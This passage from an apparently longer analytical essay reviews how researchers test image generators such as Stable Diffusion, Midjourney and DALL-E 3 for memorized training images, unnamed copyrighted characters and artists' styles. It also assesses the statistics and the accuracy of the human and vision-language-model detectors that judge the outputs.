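Testing only for exact copies can miss most of the copying. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, ran Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts known to cause memorization. When they compared each picture only with the training image belonging to its prompt, their test confirmed no copies. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures copied some image on their list of candidates.

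Generic prompts can also produce template copies. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) combined 108 product names, mostly from online shops, with simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts using 43 of the names produced at least one template, with 67 templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person, presumably someone who had modelled for a shop. A user could easily assume the face was invented.

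Researchers identified many of the near-exact copies of training images by eye, because an automatic check for matching edges often missed copies that were obvious to a person. The judgments of 70 volunteers in a study supported the researchers' own.

They also searched collections of real prompts. About 1 in 560 Midjourney prompts contained one of the product names they had already identified. They picked 35 short prompts containing these names from that collection and a similar one of Stable Diffusion prompts, ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got template copies from 15. Because all 35 contained these names, that rate is far higher than the rate for prompts in general. The search does show that people type such prompts without trying to extract anything.

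### How similar is similar enough?

Studies that use SSCD set different thresholds for copying, so a picture that scores 0.4 can count as a copy in one study but not in another. Somepalli and colleagues looked at scores above 0.5. Kim and colleagues called a prompt memorized if at least one of 20 pictures scored above 0.7, and a 2026 study of Stable Diffusion 3 used 0.30.

Majhi and Bagchi argue that a threshold alone also doesn't show how often it will be wrong. They argue that checking whether a picture is closer to its suspected source than to random images doesn't solve this, because a caption describes its image, so even an entirely new picture made from that caption will tend to resemble the image. In their test, this comparison wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized.

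To set a baseline, the researchers generated pictures from the captions of images that the model had not memorized and measured how similar each picture was to the original image. They then tested 61 images that earlier studies had found Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce. For each one, they compared the median SSCD similarity score of the pictures from its trigger prompts with the medians for 300 control captions. The test confirmed 36 of the 61, with the expected share of false discoveries held to 5%.

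The usual rule, which requires only one picture to score above 0.5, flagged 39 images, but only 30 images were on both lists. Much of the disagreement comes from images that the model copies only occasionally, which have a low median score but a few high ones. A version of the test based on the highest score confirmed about 46. So the usual rule seems to find mostly real copies, at least when the suspected source is known. Only one of the 2,365 control pictures scored above 0.5 against its own source. This low false-alarm rate doesn't apply to the 1.88% reported by Somepalli and colleagues, because they compared each picture with 12 million images, which allows many more accidental matches.

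The choice of measure matters even more than the threshold. Of the 1,826 pictures that Majhi and Bagchi generated from trigger prompts, only 39 were pixel-level copies, and these came from five training images. Most of the remaining copying was in the layout.

### What is known about newer models

Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another family of image generators, for memorization. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because most earlier studies had. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) also tests version 1.4, on a cleaned-up version of Webster's list with 70 exact and 24 template copies. Much of what researchers know about copying therefore comes from one old model and a few hundred prompts.

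In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 report running a version of the extraction procedure before and after removing near-duplicates from the training data, and finding far fewer copies afterwards. But they tested small models trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't give a copy rate for the model they released.

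*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 3 on 500 prompts associated with memorization in older versions. Only 32 gave an SSCD score above 0.30, which is a large drop, especially with such a low threshold. However, the prompts were chosen because they produced memorized images in older models, and Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other images that these prompts don't produce. The study leaves a systematic investigation to future work.

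Yarkoni and colleagues took product prompts that had produced template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. The newer models produced some template copies, though fewer than older models did. The researchers give no rates. Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes reproduced only fragments of a known template, such as a person in the same pose. This suggests that newer models return the old copies less often. It is unknown whether they copy less overall, because finding out would require a new search based on their own training data.

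### What a search for copies cannot rule out

A search finds only the copies its prompts bring up, and better methods keep finding more. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) used no prompts in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. They added a large amount of noise to a picture, let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeated this thousands of times. The picture changed for a while, then settled on one scene, sometimes for more than 2,000 rounds. Many of these scenes were memorized stock photographs, watermarks or shop templates, including some that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted training images from models trained without captions, which people had generally considered much safer. They sorted a model's own pictures into clusters of similar ones, then steered the model towards one cluster at a time.

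Models also retain traces of images that nobody has extracted. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, but a test for whether a given image was in the training set correctly identified about 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A tester without the training data can still find some copies by searching the web for the originals, as Yarkoni and colleagues did for Midjourney. If the search finds nothing, the picture may be new, or the original may not be online. The number of confirmed copies is therefore only a lower bound, and a count of zero doesn't show that a model makes no copies.

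A model that produces no near-exact copies of its training images could still draw Mario every time somebody types "videogame, plumber", so even a complete search for copies would provide little evidence about whether the model reproduces characters.

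## Testing for characters the prompt does not name

The simplest way to test for memorized characters is to type prompts that don't name any and look at the pictures. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in January 2024 by cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and artist Reid Southen, reports the results of this test on Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Southen, who has worked on major films, generated the pictures.

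### Examples without a rate

Many of Southen's first prompts named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and Midjourney returned pictures nearly identical to shots from well-known films. The two then left out film and character names and still got Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. Eventually the single word "screencap" produced close matches to film frames. DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, returned a set of trademarked characters for "animated toys". Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* reports a separate test with some of the same prompts, in which "animated toys" and "outer space bounty hunter" again gave pictures clearly based on existing characters.

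"Screencap" is only partly a generic prompt, because a screencap is a still from a film or programme, and anyone who types the word should expect an image that looks like one. "Animated toys" is more convincingly generic, since toys can look like almost anything.

These examples prove that a prompt can produce a character it doesn't name, but not how often this happens. Marcus and Southen found "hundreds of examples" in two weeks but don't report how many pictures they generated, so the rate can't be calculated. Even with that total, the rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because they were looking for prompts that worked. They make a similar point about language models, calling near-verbatim outputs "existence proofs" that don't directly show how often such outputs occur.

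The result also depends on the service. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* notes that "animated sponge" produced SpongeBob and "video game Italian" produced Mario in Microsoft Designer. The same prompts gave harmless pictures in ChatGPT, which used the same image model with more safeguards. But one ChatGPT user asked for concept art of a plumber exploring pipes full of treasure and got a man who shared little with Mario except a red cap. When the user then asked for the character to look into the camera, ChatGPT produced a perfect copy of Mario, which a tester who stopped after one picture would have missed.

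Outsiders can test a commercial service only as long as the company lets them. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue. It also added a rule against using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights, which could cover this kind of testing.

### From characters to trigger words

He and colleagues searched for such prompts more systematically. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario, and ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model. For each character, they asked GPT-4 for 50 keywords that described the character's appearance or were closely related to it. They then ranked the keywords in three ways:

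- Embedding similarity. The keywords that the image model's text encoder treats most like the character's name come first, on the idea that they may have much the same effect.
- Co-occurrence. For each keyword, they counted the documents that contain both the keyword and the character's name. They did this for the image captions in LAION-2B, a collection widely used to train image generators, and for three collections of ordinary text.
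- The language model's own order. As a baseline, they asked the language model for a short list and took the words it considered most likely.

None of these rankings requires generating a picture, so they are a cheap way to find promising prompts. To test them, the researchers generated pictures from the top-ranked words and calculated two scores. They call the first DETECT:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C \in D} d(C, I_C)$$

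$D$ is the list of 50 characters, and $I_C$ is the picture generated from the prompt for character $C$. The value $d$ is 1 if the detector recognizes $C$ in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. DETECT is the number of characters the detector recognized, from 0 to 50.

The other score, CONS, measures whether the user still gets the general kind of thing they wanted:

$$\text{CONS} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{C \in D} c(s(C), I_C)$$

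Here $s(C)$ is a short general description of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The researchers give a second model the picture and ask whether it shows a cartoon mouse. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is $c$. Prompting with the characters' names gave a CONS of about 0.74. When the researchers replaced three letters of each name at random, CONS fell to 0.33, which they treat as low.

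A picture of Mickey Mouse scores well on CONS because he is a cartoon mouse. CONS is mainly useful for judging remedies, since a service could reduce DETECT to zero by returning a blank picture every time.

This table gives averages over three runs on Playground v2.5:

| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 | CONS |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 0.78 |
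| 5 keywords ranked by LAION captions | 19.7 | 0.74 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 0.76 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 0.78 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 0.78 |

Prompting with names produced about 60% of the characters. For descriptions, He and colleagues give a headline figure of about 48%, or 24 characters, which is higher than the average in the table. It matches their result when they used only the description of each character, out of 100, that was most similar to the name according to the text encoder. The least similar descriptions produced only 16 characters, so wording makes a large difference.

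Five keywords ranked by captions did about as well as a full description. The gap between them was 1.3 characters, which is smaller than the variation of nearly 3 characters between runs. With 20 keywords, the rankings by captions and by embedding similarity both did better than the description.

Captions usually showed better than ordinary text which words make a model draw a character, probably because image models learn from captions. This result fits the explanation that a model draws Mario for "videogame, plumber" because those words often accompany pictures of him.

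Changing one random letter in each character's name cut the number of characters the generator reproduced from about 30 to 8, and changing three letters cut it to 1. Adding irrelevant words such as "dancing" made little difference. A slightly misspelled name can therefore be much less effective than a good description that doesn't include the name.

He and colleagues also got DALL-E 3 to produce characters by describing them, although the service blocked their names. They give examples but don't report how often this worked. For Playground, they generated one picture per character in each run, so a score of 21 could mean that the same 21 characters appeared every time or that the set partly changed between runs.

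### What the triggers say about unwitting users

The rate that matters for unwitting users is the chance that an ordinary prompt produces a character. It depends on two things:

$$r = \sum_q P(q)\, P(\text{character} \mid q)$$

$P(q)$ is how often people who have no character in mind write prompt $q$, and $P(\text{character} \mid q)$ is how often that prompt produces a character. The trigger experiment measures only $P(\text{character} \mid q)$, and only for prompts that the researchers built to make it high. Suppose one in every 1,000 prompts these people write is a perfect trigger and the rest never produce a character. A study of the triggers would find a rate of 100%, but the rate for users would be 0.1%.

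Many of the triggers are also prompts that only somebody thinking of the character would write. In *Prompt-Character Divergence*, Wang and Haverals made keyword prompts with He and colleagues' method. Their prompt for Batman is "dark, batmobile, black, Batarang, night". Their prompt for Sonic the Hedgehog includes "Sega" and "Sonic boom", and Yoda's includes "Star Wars". Ranking by co-occurrence favours such words because a word found mostly alongside a character's name tends to belong to that character's world.

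Wang and Haverals also tried natural-language prompts, ranging from vague ("blue hedgehog running") to very specific. They generated 200 pictures with each of three open models, covering ten characters, and had three people judge whether each picture resembled the character. They then sorted the pictures by two measures. One was how similar the prompt was to the character's name, according to a text encoder. The other was the difference

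$$\cos(\text{picture}, \text{name}) - \cos(\text{picture}, \text{prompt})$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity between two items after encoders have converted both into lists of numbers. A higher value means that the picture leans more towards the character than the prompt would suggest.

For DeepFloyd IF, the paper reports that 76.7% of pictures with general prompts and a strong lean towards the character resembled it. That figure is higher than the overall rate for general prompts because it covers only pictures that already leaned towards the character. Among pictures with general prompts and a weak lean, 19.0% resembled it. Across both groups, the rate was 44% (44 of 101 pictures), compared with 54% (53 of 99) for the more explicit prompts.

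Even 44% is too high a figure for truly generic prompts. The prompt that Wang and Haverals list as least similar to its character's name describes a plumber with a moustache, a red cap with an emblem, a red shirt and blue overalls among pipes, coins and brick blocks. The encoder gave it a similarity of just 0.057 to "Mario", but most people could easily guess the character. Wang and Haverals acknowledge that detailed prompts can score low on this measure even when they clearly describe a character.

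Other examples are closer to what an unwitting user might type. *AMCR* reports that "a man wearing a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park" can produce something very like Mickey Mouse. A person could want that scene with an invented mouse, although the researchers again started from the character. Marcus and Southen relay an account from a user of the social network X, whose friend had put a generated picture into a video. The prompt was "man smoking cig in style of 60s", and the result nearly duplicated a Getty photograph of Paul McCartney, reportedly without the friend realizing it. The research is meant to be about this kind of unwitting copying, but this example is a single second-hand account.

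So it is reasonable to believe that people sometimes get a known character without meaning to. The 48% from descriptions is very weak evidence of how often this happens, and so is the average of 27–28% that Hoag and colleagues found across 14 generators with indirect prompts, because both tests started from the target character.

### What studies of real prompts have looked for

Apparently nobody has published how often a random sample of real users' prompts produces characters the prompts don't name. Yarkoni and colleagues came closest by searching real prompts, but they were looking for copied shop images rather than characters. They couldn't check what Midjourney users had originally seen because the links to those images no longer worked. They say a larger study is needed to find the true prevalence.

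The data for such a test already exist. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) released 189,432 prompts from Midjourney users and 757,728 pictures, four for each prompt. They were studying "default images", the similar pictures a generator returns for unrelated prompts whose words it can't interpret. They found 4,715 clusters of possible default images, containing 4.84% of the pictures. They warn that this isn't the overall prevalence, partly because they kept only prompts less than 25 characters long.

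A researcher could remove the prompts that name or clearly describe a character and check the pictures made from the rest for known characters. This would show how often such characters appear with short prompts on the versions of Midjourney in use at the time. Short prompts may not be typical, since they leave more for the model to fill in. Simonen and colleagues also observe that familiar words act like magnets, and that even "donald" in a Midjourney prompt may produce Donald Trump. A person who wanted a picture of a different Donald would then be an unwitting user.

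### A test that gives a rate

A test of unintended reproduction could go as follows.

1. Collect prompts from people who have no character in mind. A tester can draw them at random from a service's logs, or give volunteers everyday tasks such as illustrating a party invitation. Before generating anything, remove prompts that name a character, film or game, or that clearly describe a particular character. Keep prompts that are merely suggestive, because a rule strict enough to exclude "videogame, plumber" would exclude the cases the test is meant to find.
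2. Fix the settings in advance. These include the model or service, the date, the guidance scale, the number of pictures per prompt and the list of seeds. He and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3 for Playground, while Hoag and colleagues used 7.5 for their open models, which is one reason not to compare their rates directly. Using one seed for every prompt is also risky, since Simonen and colleagues found that a fixed seed was the best way to make unrelated prompts produce similar pictures.
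3. Check every picture for any known character, without showing the prompt to the person or model doing the checking. DETECT counts only the intended character, but a prompt without a target has no intended character. Mistakes matter more here than in a trigger experiment, because a detector that wrongly flags 2% of pictures would hide a true rate of 1%.
4. Count the results for each prompt and each character, and record refusals separately.
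5. Report the rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

The separate counts matter because the same average can describe very different situations. A rate of 5% could mean that every prompt produces a character one time in 20, or that one prompt in 20 does so every time. A company could deal with the second case by fixing a few prompts. Rates also vary widely between characters. In Wang and Haverals's test, images for superheroes such as Batman and Spider-Man resembled their targets 76.7% of the time, compared with 20–22% for Pikachu and Tinker Bell.

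The tester also has to say whether the rate is per picture or per prompt. If each picture has a 10% chance of showing a character, a user who receives four at once has a 34% chance ($1 - 0.9^4$) of seeing a character in at least one of them.

A result of zero needs an interval as much as any other result. Suppose that a tester generates one picture from each of 300 prompts and finds no characters. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

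$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. On a service that makes a million pictures a day from similar prompts, that would be 10,000 pictures with characters a day. As a rule of thumb, finding zero characters in $n$ pictures means the rate could still be up to about $3/n$, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 pictures. If the tester had instead found six characters in 300 pictures, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

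These calculations assume that the pictures are independent, which isn't true if many come from the same prompt. With $m$ pictures per prompt, a total of $n$ pictures is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one prompt are. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about the others, and 1 if a prompt produces a character either every time or never. Suppose the 300 pictures come from 30 prompts with ten pictures each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent pictures, and finding no characters allows a rate of up to about 5%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth only 30, and the limit is nearly 10%. To estimate an overall rate, it is therefore better to use many prompts with one or two pictures each. Repeating a prompt many times is useful for a different purpose, namely finding out how reliably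 that prompt produces a character.

A general sample also provides little evidence about any one character. If only two of the 300 prompts mention plumbers, Mario's absence from the images is weak evidence that the generator won't produce him when people ask for a plumber. Testing for Mario requires a few hundred ordinary prompts about plumbers and video games, again from people who weren't thinking of him.

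Prompts built from a character are still better for checking whether a new version of a model has improved. If an update halved the rate on generic prompts from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 4,700 independent pictures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the same update halved the rate on descriptions from 48% to 24%, about 60 pictures from each would be enough.

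## Judging whether an image shows a known character

Every rate in the previous tests depends on the detector, the person or model that judges whether a picture shows a known character. If the detector is often wrong, generating more pictures won't fix the rate. People can check a few hundred pictures, but Hoag and colleagues generated tens of thousands, so large studies use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in text.

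### How well people and models agree

The only standard for recognition is human judgement, and people don't always agree. Luxi He and colleagues had six of their own researchers independently mark whether each of 200 generated pictures, ten for each of 20 characters, showed a copyrighted character. They treated the majority view as correct. GPT-4V, the OpenAI model they used as a detector, matched the majority view for 82.5% of the pictures.

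Some of this agreement is luck, since two judges who each answer "yes" at random half the time will agree on half of the pictures. Cohen's kappa is a score that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-4V scored 0.648 against the majority. Pairs of researchers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and GPT-4V scored slightly lower against individual researchers, so it was a somewhat less reliable judge than another member of the team would have been.

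With only 200 pictures, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 77% to 87%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pictures show only 20 characters. The accuracy also doesn't separate false alarms, which raise the measured rate of detected characters, from misses, which lower it. In the trigger experiment, GPT-4V detected an average of 21 characters out of 50 when the prompts were descriptions. An error rate of 17.5% would mean about nine wrong judgments. The generator would have drawn about 12 of the characters if all nine were false alarms, or about 30 if all nine were misses.

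The wording of the question also matters. He et al. got their best results by asking whether the picture showed any copyrighted character. When they asked about a specific character by name, GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 69%. On pictures of 50 other characters, the same change lowered accuracy from 80% to 58%. Naming the character probably makes the model answer "yes" too often, though the researchers don't report which kind of mistake increased.

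### Precision, recall and F1

Hoag and colleagues tested their candidate detectors on a much larger set of 14,809 images. They generated 8,881 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and collected the other 5,928 from the web. Each image belonged to one of 201 targets (characters, celebrities or logos). People checked whether each image showed its target, which gave 6,885 positives and 7,924 negatives.

They tried 14 open vision-language models. The best, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines two other measures, precision and recall, and the published figures are enough to work out both. An accuracy of 67.7% means about 4,783 errors. If $TP$ is the number of positives that the detector flagged, then

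$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \text{errors}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.713}{0.287} \times 4{,}783 \approx 5{,}942$$

The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 5,942 | 943 | 6,885 |
| Target absent | 3,840 | 4,084 | 7,924 |

These counts give the following results:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
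| Recall | Share of positives that the detector flags | 5,942 / 6,885 = 86% |
| Precision | Share of flagged images that are positives | 5,942 / 9,782 = 61% |
| False-positive rate | Share of negatives that the detector flags | 3,840 / 7,924 = 48% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 71% |

By these labels, the detector missed one positive in seven and flagged almost half of the negatives. Its F1 of 71% makes it sound more accurate than that because F1 ignores the negatives that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. A program that flagged every image in this set would have an F1 of 63%, which is higher than the score of the worst of the 14 models (57.8%).

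A larger model didn't solve the problem. The chosen detector did about as well as, or better than, a version with 235 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many. When the chosen detector correctly flagged an image with a single target, it gave the right name about 90% of the time. In the rest, it was credited with a detection despite naming the wrong character.

### The tendency to flag everything

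Earlier models had the same weakness. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario, with 200 pictures for each character. Many of the pictures were deliberate near misses. The researchers made these by describing a character in the prompt and putting its name in a negative prompt, which steers the picture away from whatever it names. The result might be a man in red and gold armour who isn't quite Iron Man. Ten people who knew all five characters voted on 50 ambiguous pictures.

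Hoag and colleagues report that recall was generally above 0.8 and precision below 0.6, but there were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o mini reached a precision of 0.82 for Super Mario after the researchers gave it a few labelled examples.

High recall is easy to get by flagging nearly everything, and Claude 3.5 seems to have done that when it had no examples:

| | Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man | Superman | Super Mario |
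|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures showing the character | 41% | 51% | 44% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5's precision | 42% | 51% | 43% | 55% | 64% |

Claude 3.5's recall was 100% for every character, and its precision was always within two points of the share of positives, which is the precision a detector would get by flagging every picture. Examples helped, raising its precision for Spider-Man from 42% to 56%. At least one other result looks wrong. GPT-4o is listed with 100% recall and 37% precision for Batman, but flagging every picture would have given it 51% precision.

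To find out why the models flagged near misses, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about its false alarms. Its answers cited single features, such as golden armour or a moustache, and the researchers conclude that models concentrate on such features and don't judge the character as a whole. They may be right, but they asked the model for "a plausible reason" to call the picture a violation. A model will probably produce a reason for almost any picture, so its answers are weak evidence of what caused the mistake.

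The F1 scores don't support Hoag and colleagues' claim that Qwen3-VL is a substantial step up from earlier models, though the claim may well be true. The figures for GPT-4o mini with examples average about 75% across the five characters, which is higher than Qwen3-VL's 71%. But the two studies used different images, so these scores can't establish which model is the better detector.

### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

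If a tester knows a detector's recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, there is a standard correction for its mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the true share of pictures that show a character. The detector flags a share $R$ of those and a share $F$ of the rest, so the observed rate is

$$r = R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{r - F}{R - F}$$

Hoag and colleagues observed an average rate of up to 28% with indirect prompts. Putting that into the formula with the error rates from their own validation gives

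$$\pi = \frac{0.28 - 0.485}{0.863 - 0.485} \approx -0.54$$

A rate of minus 54% is impossible. A detector that wrongly flags 48% of pictures would flag 48% even if none of them showed anything protected, so it couldn't have produced a rate of 28%. The 28% counts refused prompts as if they had produced harmless pictures, but this doesn't explain the gap. Services refused 7–8% of these prompts on average, and leaving them out raises the observed rate only to about 30%.

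The detector's false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark pictures than on the validation images. How much lower is unknown, because nobody labelled the benchmark pictures by hand. The true rate behind an observed 28% depends heavily on the answer:

| False-positive rate on the benchmark | True rate if recall is 86% | True rate if recall is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 42% |
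| 15% | 18% | 29% |
| 25% | 5% | 9% |

Comparisons between generators are safer, but only if the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. The measured gap between two generators is then the true gap multiplied by $R - F$. With the validation figures, generators that differed by 10 percentage points would seem to differ by less than 4. But if one generator draws more convincing near misses than another, the detector could show a gap that doesn't exist.

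### Why error rates don't carry over

The validation labels are one likely reason for the impossible result. For each image, people recorded whether it showed its target and whether it showed more than one protected thing. But Hoag and colleagues instructed the detector to flag any character, celebrity or logo, even a partial or altered one. If an image collected for Donkey Kong showed only Mario, the first label would be negative, so correctly detecting Mario would count as a false positive. The second label wouldn't reveal the problem, because Mario is the only protected thing in the image. An ordinary web photograph with a brand name on somebody's shirt could cause the same error.

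Some of the 3,840 false positives are therefore probably correct detections, which would make the real false-positive rate lower than 48%. The researchers counted negatives that showed several protected things, but they don't describe relabelling or removing them. Without new labels, we can't tell how many false positives were real mistakes.

The negatives may also have been unusually difficult to classify. Every generated image came from a prompt that named its target, so a negative was typically a failed attempt to draw that target, such as a superhero in slightly the wrong costume. In the benchmark, an indirect prompt could describe only a tall man with blue eyes and a strong jaw, and an image of some other man who fits that description should be easier to recognize as a negative. Images prompted by people with no character in mind, such as illustrations for a party invitation, would probably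 be easier still.

Precision carries over even less well than the other measures because it depends directly on how many pictures show a character. A much better detector, with a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 2%, has a precision of 98% if half of the pictures show a character. If only one in 100 does, its precision drops to 30%, so most of the pictures it flags are false alarms. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision on generic prompts, where characters may be rare.

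The best solution is to have people label a random sample of the pictures from the test itself. The tester draws one sample from the pictures that the detector flagged and another from those it didn't. Say that the detector flagged 28% of all pictures, and that people find a character in 70% of the flagged sample and 5% of the other. The estimated true rate is

$$0.28 \times 0.70 + 0.72 \times 0.05 \approx 0.23$$

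This estimate can't be negative, and it doesn't rely on error rates from a different set of images. The samples must be large enough to make it precise, especially the sample of unflagged pictures, because there are usually so many of these that even a small share of misses adds up.

### Bringing detectors closer to human judgment

Since the wording of the question affects a detector so much, one way to improve the detector is to search for better wording. *COPYLENS* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A vision-language model judges a set of pictures using one version of the instructions, and the software calculates the kappa between its answers and human labels. A language model then uses the score to rewrite the instructions, and the cycle repeats without changing the detector itself.

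Jin and colleagues collected more than 7,000 generated pictures of over 100 characters, with human labels, and report that their method improves detection by 5% to 10% over earlier ones. According to an online summary of *COPYLENS*, five people labelled each picture and the majority label was used. The summary gives a kappa of 0.58 and a false-positive rate of 13% for the question that He and colleagues had used, compared with 0.62 and 9% for the new instructions. Retraining the detector on labelled pictures did worse than either, at 0.54 and 21%.

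The improvement is modest, and a false-positive rate of 9% would still swamp a true rate of 1%.

CopyJudge, a method from 2025, compares a generated picture with a suspected original instead of checking whether the picture shows anything protected. It breaks both images into elements, and several models debate whether the two are substantially similar. According to the summary of *COPYLENS*, this takes much more computing. CopyJudge also needs a suspected original, so it suits a dispute over one picture better than a search through thousands of pictures for any known character.

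These studies also differ in what they count as human judgment. A majority of ordinary viewers can establish that people recognize a character, but not that the image is legally similar to it. In *MCID*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had legal experts label the pictures in their benchmark, which covers several kinds of copying. Their detector combines a vision-language model with methods that compare image features. Labels from ordinary viewers are better for testing what users will recognize, while a company worried about lawsuits may learn more from the experts' labels.

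### Characters the detector doesn't know

A detector without reference pictures can name only characters it learned about in training, so it probably misses minor characters more often than famous ones. Hoag and colleagues found recognizable material 1.7 times as often with more popular targets as with less popular ones, but warn that this may overstate the difference. If a generator drew both groups equally often, and the detector recognized 90% of the famous characters and 53% of the others with no false alarms, the observed rates would still differ by a factor of 1.7.

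The validation can't show how large this effect is. Hoag and colleagues dropped the positive images of any target that had fewer than ten, which left positives for only 123 of the 201 targets. The detector's recall of 86% therefore excludes the other 78. Many of these were probably less famous, since a generator or an image search is more likely to fail on an obscure name.

Even the less popular targets weren't especially obscure. The researchers got their list from Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, so every target was well known enough for that model to name. The 50 additional characters that He and colleagues used to check GPT-4V are no better for testing recognition of obscure characters, because they include Shrek, Hello Kitty and Bugs Bunny.

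Human panels have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues could screen their participants for familiarity with Batman and Mario, but few people would recognize a minor character from an old video game. Showing the panel or the detector reference pictures would help only if the tester already suspected which character might appear, and a generic prompt doesn't indicate one. Current tests are therefore most likely to miss the same characters that users are least likely to notice.

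## Testing for an artist's or studio's style

Style is harder to test for than a character. Viewers can usually say whether a picture shows Mario, but a style has no agreed boundary and artists often share one. Claude Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau all painted Impressionist landscapes, so a generated river scene that resembles a Monet may resemble a Sisley or a Loiseau just as closely. Subject matter is also easy to mistake for style, since even a photograph of a water lily pond reminds people of Monet.

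### Separating style from subject matter

Many image-comparison networks learn to ignore style. During training, software makes two altered versions of an image, for example by changing its colours or blurring it, and the network learns to convert both into similar lists of numbers. It therefore learns to ignore differences in colour and sharpness, which are part of style.

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, kept this kind of training but only flipped, rotated and resized the images, which leaves their style intact. They added a second kind of training on 511,921 web images, with 3,840 tags for artists, movements and media taken from the captions. Here the network learns to give similar numbers to images that share a tag. In its standard form, the penalty for two such images $i$ and $j$ is

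$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two lists, $k$ runs over all the other images in the training batch, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The penalty is small when $i$ is much closer to $j$ than to the rest. For example, if the batch has only one image besides $i$ and $j$, $s_{ij}$ is 0.8, and the third image's similarity to $i$ is 0.6, the penalty is 0.127. If the third image's similarity to $i$ is 0.3 instead, the penalty is 0.007. A Van Gogh portrait and a Van Gogh landscape share a tag but not a subject, so the network has to find something else they have in common.

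To match an output to an artist, the researchers average the lists for the artist's paintings into a "prototype". They then multiply each entry in the output's list by the matching entry in the prototype and add up the results to get a score. After looking through generated pictures for 96 artists, they suggest that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. They give no error rates for these rules of thumb.

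The measure works well on real art but often confuses similar painters. The test used paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. The other painting rated most similar to a test painting was by the same artist 65% of the time, compared with 59% for CLIP and 0.09% by chance. Most errors were between artists in the same movement. The measure confused Monet with Loiseau and Sisley, and Picasso with his fellow Cubist Braque, so a high score for Picasso may only be evidence of Cubism.

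Ordinary viewers can't settle such cases either. When 30 untrained people had to pick which of four images was by the same artist as a given image, they did worse than all but one of the networks tested. A panel that can recognize Batman may therefore not be able to reliably recognize an illustrator's style.

### Describing a style by its attributes

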